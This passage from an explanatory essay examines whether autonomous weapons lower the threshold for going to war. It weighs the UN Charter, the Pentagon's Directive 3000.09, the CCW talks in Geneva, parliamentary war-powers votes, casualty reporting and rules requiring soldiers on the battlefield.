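Like just war theory, international law separates the decision to go to war from conduct within it. The UN Charter forbids a state to use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Once fighting begins, a different body of law requires both sides to attack only military targets and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. A state that starts a war illegally can therefore still comply with the law on conduct in every strike it makes.

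The Charter already prohibits many of the wars Dawes fears, whatever weapons a government uses, but it is hard to enforce because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself. Rules written for autonomous weapons mostly deal with reliability and conduct.

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive's stated purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack. The weapons need realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new kinds before development and again before use. These officials consider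 whether a weapon will do what its commanders intend and comply with the law, but they don't have to consider whether owning it would make a president readier to fight.

Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). More than 70 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations by September 2026. The group adopted its report on September 4 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

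At the review conference that November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Proposals need the agreement of all 128 members. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the compromise gives experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

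A weapon could satisfy even these rules and still make war easier to start. For example, an autonomous drone might attack only radars and missile launchers, search a small area for an hour, and return if its supervisor calls it back. It might never have hit a civilian. The Pentagon could approve such a drone, and it would probably comply with the Red Cross's proposals. A government could then send 500 of them to destroy a weaker neighbour's air defences without risking any soldiers. The attack might be a flagrant breach of the UN Charter even if every drone worked as intended.

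The Red Cross's ban on targeting people would affect the threshold for war indirectly, because a government would still need the cooperation of soldiers or drone pilots to fight infantry or hold a city. Rules on human control, by contrast, keep a person involved in the attack without putting that person in danger, and the involvement may be slight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" increasingly describes someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

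### Requiring a vote before killing

Measures aimed at the threshold have to constrain the government. One such measure would require a parliamentary vote whenever the government uses lethal force abroad, even if its own people are not in danger. Just Security recommends the National Security Powers Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would define hostilities. The version introduced in 2021 covers any use of lethal force by or against American forces, including force used remotely. It would also shorten the time limit to 20 days and automatically cut off funding if Congress did not approve. The definition would close the gap that both administrations used, and the funding cutoff would prevent a president from continuing hostilities simply because Congress failed to act.

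The wording of the law matters in Germany too. Parliament must approve armed operations abroad, but the law defines these by whether German soldiers are involved or likely to be. A drone pilot is a soldier, so the rule can cover remotely piloted drones. It is less clear how it would apply to autonomous weapons launched by someone other than a German soldier.

A parliamentary vote can stop an attack that puts few troops at risk. In August 2013, the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, which would probably have involved missiles and aircraft rather than ground troops. Britain did not take part. Many members were thinking of Iraq, and concern about an unjustified or endless war helped restrain them, as fear for soldiers might have done if ground troops had been involved. But the government was bound only by custom to hold a vote, and in 2018 Theresa May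 joined air strikes on Syria without one.

The best objection to a strict rule, found in Koh's testimony, is that an automatic deadline can end a limited operation that is protecting civilians, and an enemy who knows the date can try to wait it out. A legislature can reduce this danger by voting early, but it may be divided for reasons unrelated to the war. Requiring a vote also does not restrain a legislature that is happy to approve, as it may be when a war brings no losses. It does not bind governments that have no independent parliament either.

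A president may also ignore the rule. Trump told reporters in May 2026 that he did not think it was constitutional for lawmakers to seek an authorisation debate under the 1973 law, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*. Control of money is probably a stronger check than a better definition. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could end the boat strikes through the annual defence bill. A president has more reason to sign that bill than a resolution that only restrains him. But Congress's repeated votes on Iran show that it was far from united.

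### Publishing deployments and deaths

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments publish detailed reports on what their autonomous weapons can do, where they deploy them and what happens. They would also place independent observers in the command centres. They worry that a battlefield with few soldiers is harder for journalists and civilian leaders to see, which makes it easier to hide war crimes and weapons that perform badly.

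Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a weapon's capabilities, which could help an enemy defeat it, than to withhold a count of the dead, which gives away very little if published some months later. Governments can still choose whom to count as a civilian, as the gap between official and independent figures for American drone strikes showed. Observers not appointed by the government could limit this if they had access to the original records.

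Reports may also fail to restrain anyone. Trump and Hegseth announced many of the boat strikes themselves and posted videos of them, and the strikes continued. Information helps only if voters or legislators object to what they learn and can act on it. A report showing that none of a country's own soldiers died in a war could even make the next one more attractive. Reports are best used to support a required vote, since legislators who have to renew their approval need to know how many people the last period of fighting killed.

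### Keeping soldiers on the battlefield

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also recommend requiring a significant human presence in battle, with autonomous weapons working alongside soldiers rather than replacing them. Of the three remedies, only this one directly restores the attacker's risk of losing people. The researchers add that soldiers on the ground can signal a commitment to the laws of war and make an occupation more humane.

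A requirement to keep soldiers in danger as a check on their government would be hard to define and enforce, besides the moral objection to it. A government could station a few hundred soldiers well behind its machines and claim to have complied. If the rule specified how many people had to be within the enemy's reach, rivals would need to inspect one another's forces during a war. Governments that complied would lose soldiers they could have saved by cheating. The rule would also bind countries under attack unless it applied only to forces sent abroad, and a government that invades its neighbour usually claims to be defending itself.

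Danger to soldiers can also make a conflict worse, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested. A rule requiring soldiers to accompany the machines might prevent some wars, but it would give governments more deaths to avenge in the clashes that still occurred. The rule would make most sense for large invasions and occupations, where the loss of soldiers could deter a government from going ahead. For a patrol near a disputed border, an unarmed drone is probably safer for both sides.
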